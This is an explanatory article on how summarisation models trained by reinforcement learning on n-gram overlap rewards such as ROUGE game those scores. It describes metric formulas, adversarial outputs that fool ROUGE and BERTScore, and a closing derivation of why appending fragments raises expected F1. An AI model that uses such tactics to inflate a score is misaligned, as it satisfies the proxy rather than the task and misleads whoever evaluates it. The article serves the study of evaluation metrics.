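# Gaming n-gram overlap rewards in reinforcement learning for text summarisation

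## Summarisation, reference summaries and proxy rewards

Automatic text summarisation is the task of condensing a document, by computer program, into a shorter text that keeps its main information. Researchers mostly grade these programs by n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the overlap score counts how many n-grams a program's summary shares with a reference summary, usually one a person wrote for the same document. In the mid-2010s, several research groups also used this score to train their programs. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program produces a summary, receives a numerical reward for it, and shifts towards whatever earned high rewards. This training raised the scores but did not always improve the summaries. In a 2017 experiment, the model with the best scores wrote the least readable text.

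### Extractive and abstractive summaries

An extractive summariser builds its output entirely from passages of the source, usually whole sentences. An abstractive summariser writes new text, which may contain words and phrases that the source lacks. According to *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), copying large chunks of the source ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, but only an abstractive system can paraphrase, generalise or use outside knowledge. People who write summaries mostly paraphrase, but most programs extracted because abstraction was too difficult, until sequence-to-sequence models (neural networks that take one sequence of words as input and produce another) made it practical around 2015.

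Abstractive models introduced new errors. In a news article shown by See and colleagues, the incoming president of Nigeria is confident that his administration can thwart criminals and others who contribute to the country's instability. Their baseline abstractive model's summary said the administration was confident it could destabilise Nigeria's economy. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, report a similar error with a story about a chemical in broccoli sprouts that kills the bacterium behind most stomach cancers. Their model's headline was "broccoli sprouts contain deadly bacteria", which is fluent and takes nearly every word from the story but is false. They also found that some summaries of longer articles repeated a phrase or a whole sentence.

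People want at least three things from a summary: relevance (it has the important content), faithfulness (it is true to the source) and readability. Evaluators often split readability in two. For *SummEval* (2020), a large comparison of evaluation methods, annotators read a news article and rated summaries of it from 1 to 5 on relevance, consistency (meaning faithfulness), fluency (whether each sentence is grammatical and well written) and coherence (how well the sentences fit together). To rate relevance, they had to consider whether the summary has all of the important points and only those, a wording that *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) reuses. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) still uses the same four ratings in its evaluation prompts.

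A summary can easily have one of these qualities and lack another. The broccoli headline is fluent but unfaithful, while shuffling sentences from the article would produce a faithful summary that is incoherent. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) notes that it can be unclear what a summary should include. Relevance is therefore less settled than faithfulness, and two careful readers may disagree about it without either being wrong.

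### The two datasets

Most of the experiments use one of two collections of documents with ready-made summaries. The older is CNN/Daily Mail. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, gathered about 93,000 articles from the CNN website and 220,000 from the Daily Mail's. Both sites print a few bullet points with each article that sum up aspects of the story in new wording. To test reading comprehension, Hermann and colleagues blanked out one name in a bullet point and asked a program to fill it in from the article. Nallapati and colleagues then restored the names and joined each story's bullets in their original order to form a reference summary, with one sentence per bullet. The resulting training set has about 287,000 pairs, with articles averaging 766 words and summaries averaging 53 words in three or four sentences.

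The reference summaries began as separate highlights, not as continuous prose. They are also not hard to beat. In the OpenAI study *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that their paid labellers preferred the article's first three sentences, copied unchanged, to the reference summary. This baseline, known as lead-3, also gets strong overlap scores because news writers put the main facts at the top. In tests by See and colleagues, it scored slightly higher than their best abstractive model.

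The other collection, Reddit TL;DR, comes from the discussion site Reddit, where people who write a long post often add a short version labelled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Researchers collected about three million such posts in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues filtered these to 123,169, keeping only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that differences in length would affect judgments of quality less. They preferred this dataset to CNN/Daily Mail because simple copying does badly on it.

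In one of their examples, a man of twenty asks for advice on his first ever date. He has had a girlfriend for three years but never went on dates with her, and tomorrow he will cycle to the beach with someone he met at a festival. His own TL;DR begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified" and then asks what to bring and what to do. Someone who read only this summary might well picture a man whose long relationship has just ended, or a couple finally going out together. *Not too long do read* (2025), a later study of very short scientific summaries, calls Reddit posts informal and noisy. The labellers of Stiennon and colleagues seem to have had a similar view, as they gave the posters' own summaries full marks for overall quality only 23% of the time. In both datasets, the reference is one of many acceptable summaries, and it is sometimes mediocre.

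### Likelihood training

The standard way to train an abstractive model on such pairs is likelihood training. The model writes one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the article and the words of the summary so far. Training raises the probability of the word that comes next in the reference summary. If $x$ is the article and $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_n$ are the words of the reference, training minimises the loss

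$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x).$$

One of the reference headlines that Nallapati and colleagues print is "transactions dip at nigerian stock exchange". Given "transactions" as the first word, the next step adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives "dip" a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives "dip" a probability of 0.01. The computer calculates how each of the model's internal numbers, its parameters, affects the total loss, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it.

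This works well enough that nearly every system in the field starts from it, but between 2015 and 2017 researchers raised several complaints. The best known is that the model learns to predict each word from the correct earlier words of the reference, whereas in use it has no reference and must continue from what it has written itself. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this discrepancy exposure bias, because training never exposes the model to its own output. One odd word puts the model in a position unlike any in its training data, which makes the next word more likely to be odd as well, and the errors accumulate.

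Ranzato and colleagues point out a problem with the obvious fix, which is to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the reference as the target. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again, because that is the fifth word of the reference.

The next complaint, which partly explains the trouble in that example, is that likelihood training penalises valid rewording. For the stock exchange story, the model of Nallapati and colleagues produced "transactions at nigerian stock exchange down", which is acceptable. Likelihood training, however, treats "dip" as the only correct word after "transactions" and penalises the model for giving probability to "at". Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, observe that overlap scores allow for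 some flexibility in wording and order, whereas the likelihood loss allows for none. Stiennon and colleagues later added that the loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as harmless synonyms. Likelihood training also pushes a model to imitate bad reference summaries as closely as good ones.

Researchers compared their systems by overlap score, and the model with the lowest likelihood loss did not always score highest, so it also seemed sensible to train on the score.

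Ordinary training cannot optimise an overlap score directly, because the score is not differentiable. Training adjusts each parameter according to whether a tiny change makes the result slightly better or worse. This works for the likelihood loss because probabilities change smoothly. An overlap score, however, depends on the words the model outputs. A tiny change in a parameter usually alters no words, so the score stays the same; occasionally one word changes and the score jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for adjusting the parameters. Trying every possible output is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>40</sup> different ten-word sequences.

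Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning because it does not require the score to be differentiable. Policy gradient methods sample a summary, score it, and make it more probable if it scored above a baseline, so the reward can be any number a program can compute. Ranzato's team trained their systems on the same metrics they used to evaluate them, BLEU for translation and ROUGE-2 for summarisation. Two years later, Paulus and colleagues applied the same idea to full-length news articles.

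### Policies, rewards and proxies

In reinforcement learning, the summarisation model is called the policy, and each word it chooses is an action. After "transactions at nigerian stock exchange", for instance, a policy might choose "down" with probability 0.6, "lower" with probability 0.3, and something else the rest of the time. The reward is a number given to the finished summary, such as a reader's mark of four out of five. Training aims to maximise the average reward.

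Human readers rarely score the summaries in practice, since training may require scores for hundreds of thousands of samples, more than any team could keep up with. Researchers instead use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality they want. A very crude proxy is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. If the reference is "transactions dip at nigerian stock exchange", the sensible headline "transactions at nigerian stock exchange down" contains five of its six words. The string "exchange stock nigerian at dip transactions" contains all six, so it gets a higher reward. Real overlap scores are less crude, but they are still proxies. Stiennon and colleagues describe both ROUGE and the likelihood of a reference summary as rough proxies for summary quality.

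Because reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that already writes passable summaries, it helps to have a measure of how far training has moved it. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained policy, then for an article $x$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

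where the sum runs over all possible summaries $y$. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. Imagine that only two summaries are possible and that the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. A trained policy that splits them 0.9 to 0.1 has a divergence of 0.37. If the starting model had given the now favoured summary a probability of only 0.01, the divergence would be 3.8. The measure is large, in other words, when the policy has come to prefer text that the original model would hardly ever have written. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty based on it from the reward, partly to keep the policy near the kind of text on which they trained their scoring model.

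Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The corresponding behaviour in a system trained on a proxy is called reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

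## How n-gram overlap is computed and what it misses

A model trained on an overlap score is rewarded according to a formula short enough to work through by hand. The score that summarisation researchers use most is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Lin (2004) introduced in *ROUGE* as a way to save labour. At the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large evaluation sponsored by the US standards institute NIST, people graded the summaries that competing programs wrote. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on that scale, covering content and a few questions about language, would take over 3,000 hours. With ROUGE, people write the reference summaries once, and a computer can then score any number of systems.

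### ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L

ROUGE-N counts the n-grams that a candidate summary $S$ shares with a reference summary $R$. If $\mathrm{count}_S(g)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the candidate, and $\mathrm{count}_R(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the reference, the number of matches is

$$M_n = \sum_{g} \min\big(\mathrm{count}_S(g),\ \mathrm{count}_R(g)\big),$$

where the sum runs over all n-grams of length $n$. Taking the smaller of the two counts stops a candidate from earning credit by repeating a word more often than the reference does. Three scores follow from $M_n$:

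$$\text{recall} = \frac{M_n}{\sum_g \mathrm{count}_R(g)}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{M_n}{\sum_g \mathrm{count}_S(g)}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate reproduces, and precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that come from the reference. Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall alone. This suited DUC, which set a target length for each task, from about 10 words to about 400. When length isn't limited, a program can raise its recall just by writing more. If a candidate copies the whole reference and then adds an equal amount of irrelevant text, its ROUGE-1 recall is 1, but its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Researchers now usually report F1 multiplied by 100, so a "ROUGE-1 of 40" means an F1 of 0.40.

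ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall is the length of the LCS divided by the number of words in the reference, and its precision is the same length divided by the number of words in the candidate. Lin combined the two with a weight $\beta$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{recall} + \beta^2 \cdot \text{precision}}.$$

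Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives ordinary F1. The DUC evaluations used a value so large that only recall counted. When a summary has several sentences, ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the words that match. In Lin's example, a reference sentence has five words, $w_1$ to $w_5$. One candidate sentence shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ with it, and another shares $w_1$, $w_3$ and $w_5$. Together they match four of the five words, so recall is 0.8.

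Lin used the reference "police killed the gunman" to show why word order matters. The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 scores them equally although they have opposite meanings. ROUGE-L scores the first 0.75 and the second 0.5.

The package can optionally use a stemmer to strip word endings, so that "kill" matches "killed", and a filter to remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". It can also compare a candidate with several references.

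### BLEU

BLEU, which IBM researchers developed for machine translation, is based on precision. For each length $n$ from one to four words, it calculates the share $p_n$ of the candidate's n-grams that occur in a reference translation. It clips the counts, so an n-gram earns credit no more times than it occurs in the reference that contains it most often. Without clipping, a candidate consisting of the word "the" eight times would have perfect unigram precision against any reference that contains "the". If the reference has the word twice, clipping reduces the precision to 2/8.

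Precision rewards short outputs, since a program can include only the words it is surest of. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty. With $c$ words in the candidate and $r$ in the reference,

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big), \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r, \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

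The exponential term is the geometric mean of the four precisions. If a candidate is the first four words of an eight-word reference, all four precisions are 1, but the brevity penalty is $e^{-1}$, so the score is 0.37.

### Three candidates for one reference

Suppose the reference is "the minister resigned after the report was published", and the minister is a woman who resigned because of an official inquiry. The table shows scores for three candidates. Each has eight words, like the reference, so recall, precision and F1 are equal in every cell and BLEU's brevity penalty is 1.

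| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she quit once the inquiry findings came out | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| after the report the minister was published resigned | 1.0 | 0.571 | 0.625 | 0 |
| the minister resigned before the report was published | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The paraphrase is the only acceptable summary of the three, but it does not score higher than either of the others in any column. It uses "quit" for "resigned" and "came out" for "was published", and neither substitution matches the reference. Its only match is "the", so a version of ROUGE that removes stop words would give it zero. Stemming would not add any matches. A second reference containing "quit" or "inquiry" would, but CNN/Daily Mail has only one reference per article. Reusing the article's own words is a safer way to get matches. *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization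 Scoring* (Mu and Lim, 2022) reports that about three-quarters of the words in reference summaries also occur in the article.

The scramble gets a full ROUGE-1 score because it has all eight words of the reference and ROUGE-1 ignores their order. It loses points on ROUGE-2 because three of its seven word pairs ("report the", "minister was" and "published resigned") do not occur in the reference. Its longest common subsequence with the reference, "after the report was published", has five of the eight words. BLEU handles the scramble better, scoring it zero because no run of four words matches and the precisions are multiplied together, but it also gives the paraphrase zero. In practice, BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, where such zeros are rare.

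In slides for the workshop where he presented ROUGE, Lin (2004) described n-grams longer than one word as estimating fluency. This is partly right, as the scramble's lower ROUGE-2 shows, but the penalty for broken grammar is small when the fragments are long. The average reference in CNN/Daily Mail has 53 words, which form 52 pairs of adjacent words. Cutting it into ten pieces at arbitrary points breaks nine of those pairs, and the other 43 survive when the pieces are put in a random order. The result would be nearly unreadable, but it would have a ROUGE-1 of 1.0 and a ROUGE-2 of at least 0.83. The best summarisers score less than half as high on either measure.

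The third candidate is grammatical but false. It differs from the reference in one word, "before" instead of "after", which reverses the order of events and removes the reason for the resignation. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L still match seven of the eight words. They would give the same score if "the" were replaced with "a", because they weight every word equally. A wrong name or a missing "not" is penalised just as lightly. Neither ROUGE nor BLEU can check a claim against the source article, because the article is not an input to either formula. An accurate detail that the reference leaves out therefore lowers precision as much as an invented one.

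These candidates are extreme. Real summaries of the same story usually share names, places and numbers whatever their style, and an evaluation averages over hundreds of stories. A program that picks out the right content would probably match more n-grams on average, even if it loses points on particular sentences, though this has to be tested.

### Agreement with human ratings

Lin tested ROUGE on three years of data from DUC, a summarisation competition. Judges had compared each summary with one written by a person and estimated how much of the human summary's content it covered. Lin averaged the coverage scores and the ROUGE scores for each system, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

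The results depended on the task. For 100-word summaries of single documents in 2001, with 12 systems and 149 summaries from each, the correlation was 0.76 for ROUGE-1 and 0.84 for ROUGE-2. In 2002, with 14 systems and 295 summaries from each, it was 0.98 and 0.99. For ten-word summaries in 2003, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L reached 0.96 and 0.97, but ROUGE-2 reached only 0.75. ROUGE did worst on summaries of several documents. For 100-word summaries of this kind in 2001, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.48, which rose to 0.86 when Lin removed stop words. He thought the weaker results might be due to the small samples, about 30 summaries per system.

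These are good figures for a narrow purpose. The judges' coverage scores, like ROUGE, measured overlap with a reference. Lin did not compare ROUGE with ratings of readability or truth.

The SummEval ratings allow that comparison for neural systems. They cover 1,700 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles, 100 from each of 17 systems, with scores for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2023) gives the agreement between metrics and annotators as Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that both rank the same way minus the share that they rank in opposite ways. For ROUGE-3, which counts runs of three words, tau was 0.35 for relevance, 0.22 for coherence, 0.51 for fluency and 0.71 for consistency. Seventeen systems make 136 pairs, so a tau of 0.35 means that ROUGE-3 and the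 annotators' relevance scores ranked 92 pairs the same way and 44 in opposite ways.

ROUGE is supposed to measure relevance, and its formula does not use the article, yet ROUGE-3 agreed best with people about consistency, meaning faithfulness to the article. It also had the highest tau for consistency of all the metrics that SummEval compared. Ernst and colleagues think that most such correlations are spurious. Systems that are good in one respect tend to be good in others, so a metric that tracks relevance will also appear to track fluency. The tau between human ratings of fluency and relevance was 0.61 across systems but only 0.21 across individual summaries, so a summary's relevance is a weak guide to its fluency.

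To test their explanation, Ernst and colleagues sorted the 1,700 summaries into five groups by relevance, so that ratings within each group were roughly equal, and recalculated the correlations inside each group. For metrics designed to measure relevance, the median change in correlation was 72% for fluency and 82% for coherence, mostly downwards. When they held any of the other three qualities constant instead, the median change in the correlation with relevance was at most 18%. These metrics therefore correlated with the other qualities mostly because those qualities correlated with relevance.

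The team also damaged one system's summaries at a time to see whether its score fell below those of rivals that had originally scored significantly lower. They made the summaries unfaithful by replacing the people named with others from the same article, incoherent by shuffling the sentences, and ungrammatical by putting all the verbs into their dictionary form. For each quality, they used the metric with the best SummEval result: ROUGE-3 for faithfulness, chrF for coherence and METEOR for fluency. Only two of the 17 systems fell below those rivals after the name swaps, and none did after the other changes. The METEOR result is less surprising than it sounds, because METEOR counts a word and its stem as a match, so changing verb endings hardly affects the score. When the researchers themselves rated a sample of nine damaged systems, all nine dropped in the ranking.

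This matters for training because reinforcement learning gradually changes a single system in whatever direction raises the score, whereas the 17 systems compared were already finished and their good qualities occurred together. The correlation across those systems therefore doesn't prevent training from making the text less grammatical if the n-gram matches stay the same.

Metrics also disagree about summaries of similar quality. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, points out that the old DUC data and its successor, TAC, come from systems weaker than modern ones. Metrics that behave alike on those average summaries disagree strongly about high-scoring ones, and without human ratings of high-scoring summaries, nobody can tell which metric to trust. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring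 Range*, repeated the analysis and concluded that metrics disagree about summaries from any narrow range, good or bad, so high scores are not the cause.

Bhandari's explanation seems more natural. Nearly any metric can distinguish a summary of the right story from one of the wrong story, and a dataset with many such easy pairs will make all metrics look alike. The two explanations have much the same implication for training, though. Once a policy writes passable summaries, its samples for a given article will mostly be close in quality, and the reward has to rank those samples. Stiennon and colleagues also found that ROUGE agrees less with human readers as the summaries get better.

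### What a given score means

ROUGE has no fixed score that counts as perfect, so a ROUGE-1 of 45 doesn't mean a summary is 45% of the way to perfect. Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, examined 30 sets of news articles from DUC 2004, each with several human summaries. Lin's paper used a candidate's best match among the references, but averaging the scores over all of them had since become standard. With averaging, a summary can reach 100 only if the references all contain exactly the same n-grams, which never happens when people write them independently.

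Schluter scored the human summaries against one another, and they averaged 39.92 on ROUGE-1 and 9.39 on ROUGE-2. She also searched for the set of whole article sentences that best matched the references. This set scored 49.91 on ROUGE-1, and a set chosen for ROUGE-2 scored 16.79 on that metric. ROUGE would therefore rank a program that copies the right sentences above the people who wrote the references. The best set of whole sentences scored 63.41 on Wikipedia articles and 84.17 on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, where summaries are longer, so scores on different datasets are not comparable.

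She also proved that finding the best extract is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This is only a weak safeguard against gaming. A greedy program that adds one sentence at a time, each time taking the one with the highest score for its length, got 50.5 on the news articles. This was slightly more than the best set of whole sentences got, possibly because the program could cut its last sentence short to fit the length limit. The program needs to see the references, which a model in use cannot do. During training, however, the reward is computed from the references, so every score gives the model information about them.

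ROUGE scores also depend on the software used to compute them. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that report ROUGE and found that only 20% gave enough detail to repeat the calculation. About a third cited a specific software package, and 76% of those citations were to packages that compute incorrect scores. Grusky also compared 17 unofficial packages with Lin's original program and found that 16 produced errors.

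To see how much the settings matter, Grusky scored the same summaries, the first three sentences of each CNN/Daily Mail article, in ten ways. Turning on the stemmer raised ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points. Reporting recall instead of F1 raised it by 10.88, and failing to mark where sentences end lowered ROUGE-L by 11.17. The average gap between the five leading models at the time was 0.50 points on ROUGE-1. With a faulty but popular package and well-chosen settings, he raised the three-sentence baseline's score from 40.34 to 73.89 without changing the summaries. The best model he compared it with scored 47.78.

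Small score differences between papers are therefore weak evidence. Comparisons within one paper are safer if the team scored all its models with the same program and settings. When ROUGE is the reward, the model also learns from any errors in the package's calculations. One widely used package weights recall more heavily than precision because its programmers confused two settings of the original program. A summariser trained on its scores would have an unintended extra incentive to write longer summaries.

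### Text that scores well and says nothing

ROUGE has a reasonable defence against much of this criticism. Lin designed it to rank systems that had not been built to score well on it, and he mostly tested it on such systems, since ROUGE did not exist when research groups entered their programs in DUC 2001 and 2002. Mu and Lim add that ROUGE dates from a time when summarising meant selecting sentences from documents. Journalists had written those sentences, so they were fluent, and they kept their meaning except where a pronoun was separated from the name of the person it referred to. Systems differed mainly in which sentences they chose. Their summaries were about equally grammatical and accurate, so ROUGE's lack of any measure of grammar or truth did little harm.

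This defence depends on how systems get their matches. For extractive programs, the practical way to share many n-grams with a reference was to find the important content. An abstractive model generates its output word by word, so it can share n-grams with the reference without writing sentences. Researchers kept using ROUGE anyway. *Neural Text Summarization*, a critical review of the field's methods, notes that several groups proposed alternatives but none became popular enough to replace it.

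Sjöbergh (2007), in *Older versions of the ROUGEeval summarization evaluation system were easier to fool*, deliberately produced summaries that scored high on ROUGE but that human readers would not consider good. Mu and Lim did something similar on CNN/Daily Mail and compared the results with those of modern summarisers. Their program outputs broken sentences joined to a long string of symbols. For an article about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen's hopes of playing for England again, the output includes "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The. Former England star Andrew." The full output scored 56.84 on ROUGE-1, while a fluent summary by a leading model scored 55.45.

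The table gives averages over the test set, multiplied by 100. The pointer-generator is the model of See and colleagues, and SimCLS had the highest ROUGE scores of the real summarisers compared.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 86.44 |
| BART (2020) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS (2021) | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 88.85 |
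| Broken sentences and symbols | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 87.80 |

The broken text scores about one and a half to two points higher on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. It scores lower on ROUGE-2 because each break destroys a word pair, which is also why the scrambled sentence about the minister scored below the false one. Its ROUGE-2 score is still well above that of the pointer-generator, which produces real sentences.

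BERTScore is newer and should cope better with synonyms. A neural network called BERT turns each word or word piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, and words with similar uses get similar lists. BERTScore pairs each word of one text with the most similar word of the other and averages the similarities, so "quit" can earn credit against "resigned". But Mu and Lim found that a single full stop, submitted as the entire summary, scores about 0.892 on average with the default settings, higher than any summariser in their comparison. Summarisers also score close together, with only 0.024 between the pointer-generator and SimCLS, so a small quirk of the metric can change a score by more than years of progress in summarisation have.

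Anyone who looked at these outputs would reject them, and so would a simple filter for strings of symbols. Mu and Lim chose obvious nonsense so that they would not need human raters to show that it was bad. They also tried automatic grammar checks on 100 articles. A grammar-correction tool gave the broken text a worse result than the output of any real summariser. A measure of how many grammatical relations a text shares with the reference was less reliable, and ranked the broken text above the pointer-generator's output.

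Mu and Lim knew how the metrics' formulas worked and set out to fool them. They do not think their results discredit existing summarisers, since most of those were trained to maximise likelihood rather than the score. The 2017 model that got the best scores with the least readable summaries was trained to maximise the score, and it produced those summaries without anyone designing them to fool the metric.

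## How reinforcement learning turns an overlap score into word choices

An overlap score is a single number for a whole summary, but a model writes the summary one word at a time, so training has to convert the number into a change in the probability of each word. Self-critical training, the method Paulus and colleagues used in 2017, does this crudely by giving every word of a summary the same credit or blame.

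### One training step

The policy begins as a model that likelihood training has already taught to write passable summaries. For each article it writes two. The first is a random sample, in which a word with a probability of 0.2 comes up one time in five. The second is the greedy summary, for which the model takes the most probable word at every position. A program then scores both against the reference. If $y^s$ is the sample, $\hat{y}$ the greedy summary and $r$ the score, the loss is

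$$L = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_{t} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x).$$

Suppose the greedy summary scores 0.40 and the sampled summary scores 0.44. The loss is then −0.04 times the sum of the sample's log-probabilities. Training on this loss is the same as a step of likelihood training at 4% of its usual strength, with the sample in place of the reference.

If both summaries and the reference each have 53 words, the CNN/Daily Mail average, a difference of 0.04 in ROUGE-1 amounts to about two matching words, perhaps a surname and "after". The training step still raises the probability of all 53 words in the sample, including those that matched nothing in the reference and any that made the summary ungrammatical. If the sample had scored 0.36, the step would have lowered the probability of all 53 words, including the good ones.

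Over many samples, the credit becomes more accurate. A word that raises the score appears more often in samples that beat the greedy summary than in samples that lose to it, so its probability rises overall. If a word has no effect on the score, its probability goes up about as often as it goes down. But a training run draws few samples per article, so the probabilities of such words also drift at random, and nothing corrects the drift if it makes the text worse in ways the score doesn't measure.

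### From REINFORCE to self-critical training

The underlying algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Its aim is to increase the expected reward, $J = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y)$, where the sum runs over all possible summaries. There are far too many to add up. However, the gradient of $p(y)$ equals $p(y)$ times the gradient of $\log p(y)$, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)\,\big].$$

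The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so a single sampled output gives an estimate that is correct on average. The reward doesn't need to be differentiable because it appears only as a multiplier.

Gradient estimates from a single sample are very noisy. ROUGE is also never negative, so plain REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every sample that scores above zero, even a poor one, and the score affects only the size of the push. Subtracting a well-chosen baseline $b$ from the reward, so that the weight becomes $r(y) - b$, reduces the noise and makes samples that score below the baseline less probable. The baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the sampled words. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because $b \sum_y \nabla p(y)$ is $b$ times the gradient of the total probability, and that gradient is zero because the total is always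 1.

Ranzato and colleagues estimated the baseline with a small regression model that predicted the reward from the network's internal state. In their summarisation experiment, the system wrote a headline from the first sentence of a news article, and the reward was ROUGE-2 recall. REINFORCE never converged when they started from an untrained model, which chooses among roughly 10,000 equally likely words at each position, compared with about 50 for a trained model. They therefore started from a likelihood-trained model and applied REINFORCE only to the last two or three words of each headline, then extended it backwards in stages until it covered the whole headline.

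The headlines' ROUGE-2 score rose from 13.01 to 16.22, but their BLEU score fell from 8.16 to 5.80. When the team used BLEU as the reward instead, BLEU rose to 9.32. The difference may be partly because recall, unlike BLEU, does not penalise extra words.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, replaced the learned baseline with the score of the model's own greedy output, which removed the need to train a second model. Because a finished model normally writes greedily or nearly so, a sample earns positive weight only if it scores higher than what the model would ordinarily have written. With CIDEr, an n-gram score for image captions, as the reward, the method raised the best result on a public benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7.

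Their formula also gives the amount by which each word's score changes. At every position, the network computes an internal score for each word in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. With a weight of 0.04, the step raises the sampled word's score in proportion to $0.04\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the word's current probability. The score rises by 0.004 units for a word with a probability of 0.9 and by 0.036 units for a word with a probability of 0.1.

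Rennie and colleagues tried to assign credit more finely by giving each word its own baseline, the score the caption would get if the model completed it greedily from that point, but this brought no significant gain. Later methods mostly changed the baseline. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) changed it to reduce noise further, and GRPO, which is commonly used to train current language models, compares each sample's score with the average score of a group.

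The captioning experiments also show how much the result depends on the choice of reward. The team started with a likelihood-trained model that scored 90.9 on CIDEr, 28.6 on BLEU, 52.3 on ROUGE-L and 24.1 on METEOR. They then trained four versions of it further, each with a different metric as the reward. The table shows how much each version's scores changed from that baseline.

| Metric used as reward | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
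|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric rose most for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr also raised the other three scores, but training on METEOR lowered the other three.

### Why fragments pay

A model trained on ROUGE has a specific incentive to add scraps of text to the end of a summary. The derivation below is original and comes from none of these papers; it needs only the F1 formula. With $m$ matching words, an output of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words, precision is $m/c$ and recall is $m/r$, which gives

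$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

Now let the model add one word that has a probability $q$ of producing a new match. The expected number of matches becomes $m+q$ and the output length becomes $c+1$. The extra word raises expected F1 if

$$\frac{2(m+q)}{c+r+1} > \frac{2m}{c+r}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad q > \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

A model with an F1 of 0.40 therefore gains on average from adding any word with more than a 20% chance of matching, even if the word probably won't match. If the output and reference have 53 words each, an average of 21.2 matches gives an F1 of 0.40. Adding ten words that each have a 40% chance of matching raises the average number of matches to 25.2 and F1 to 50.4/116, or about 0.434. If each of the ten has only a 25% chance, precision drops from 0.40 to 0.38, but F1 still rises to 0.409.

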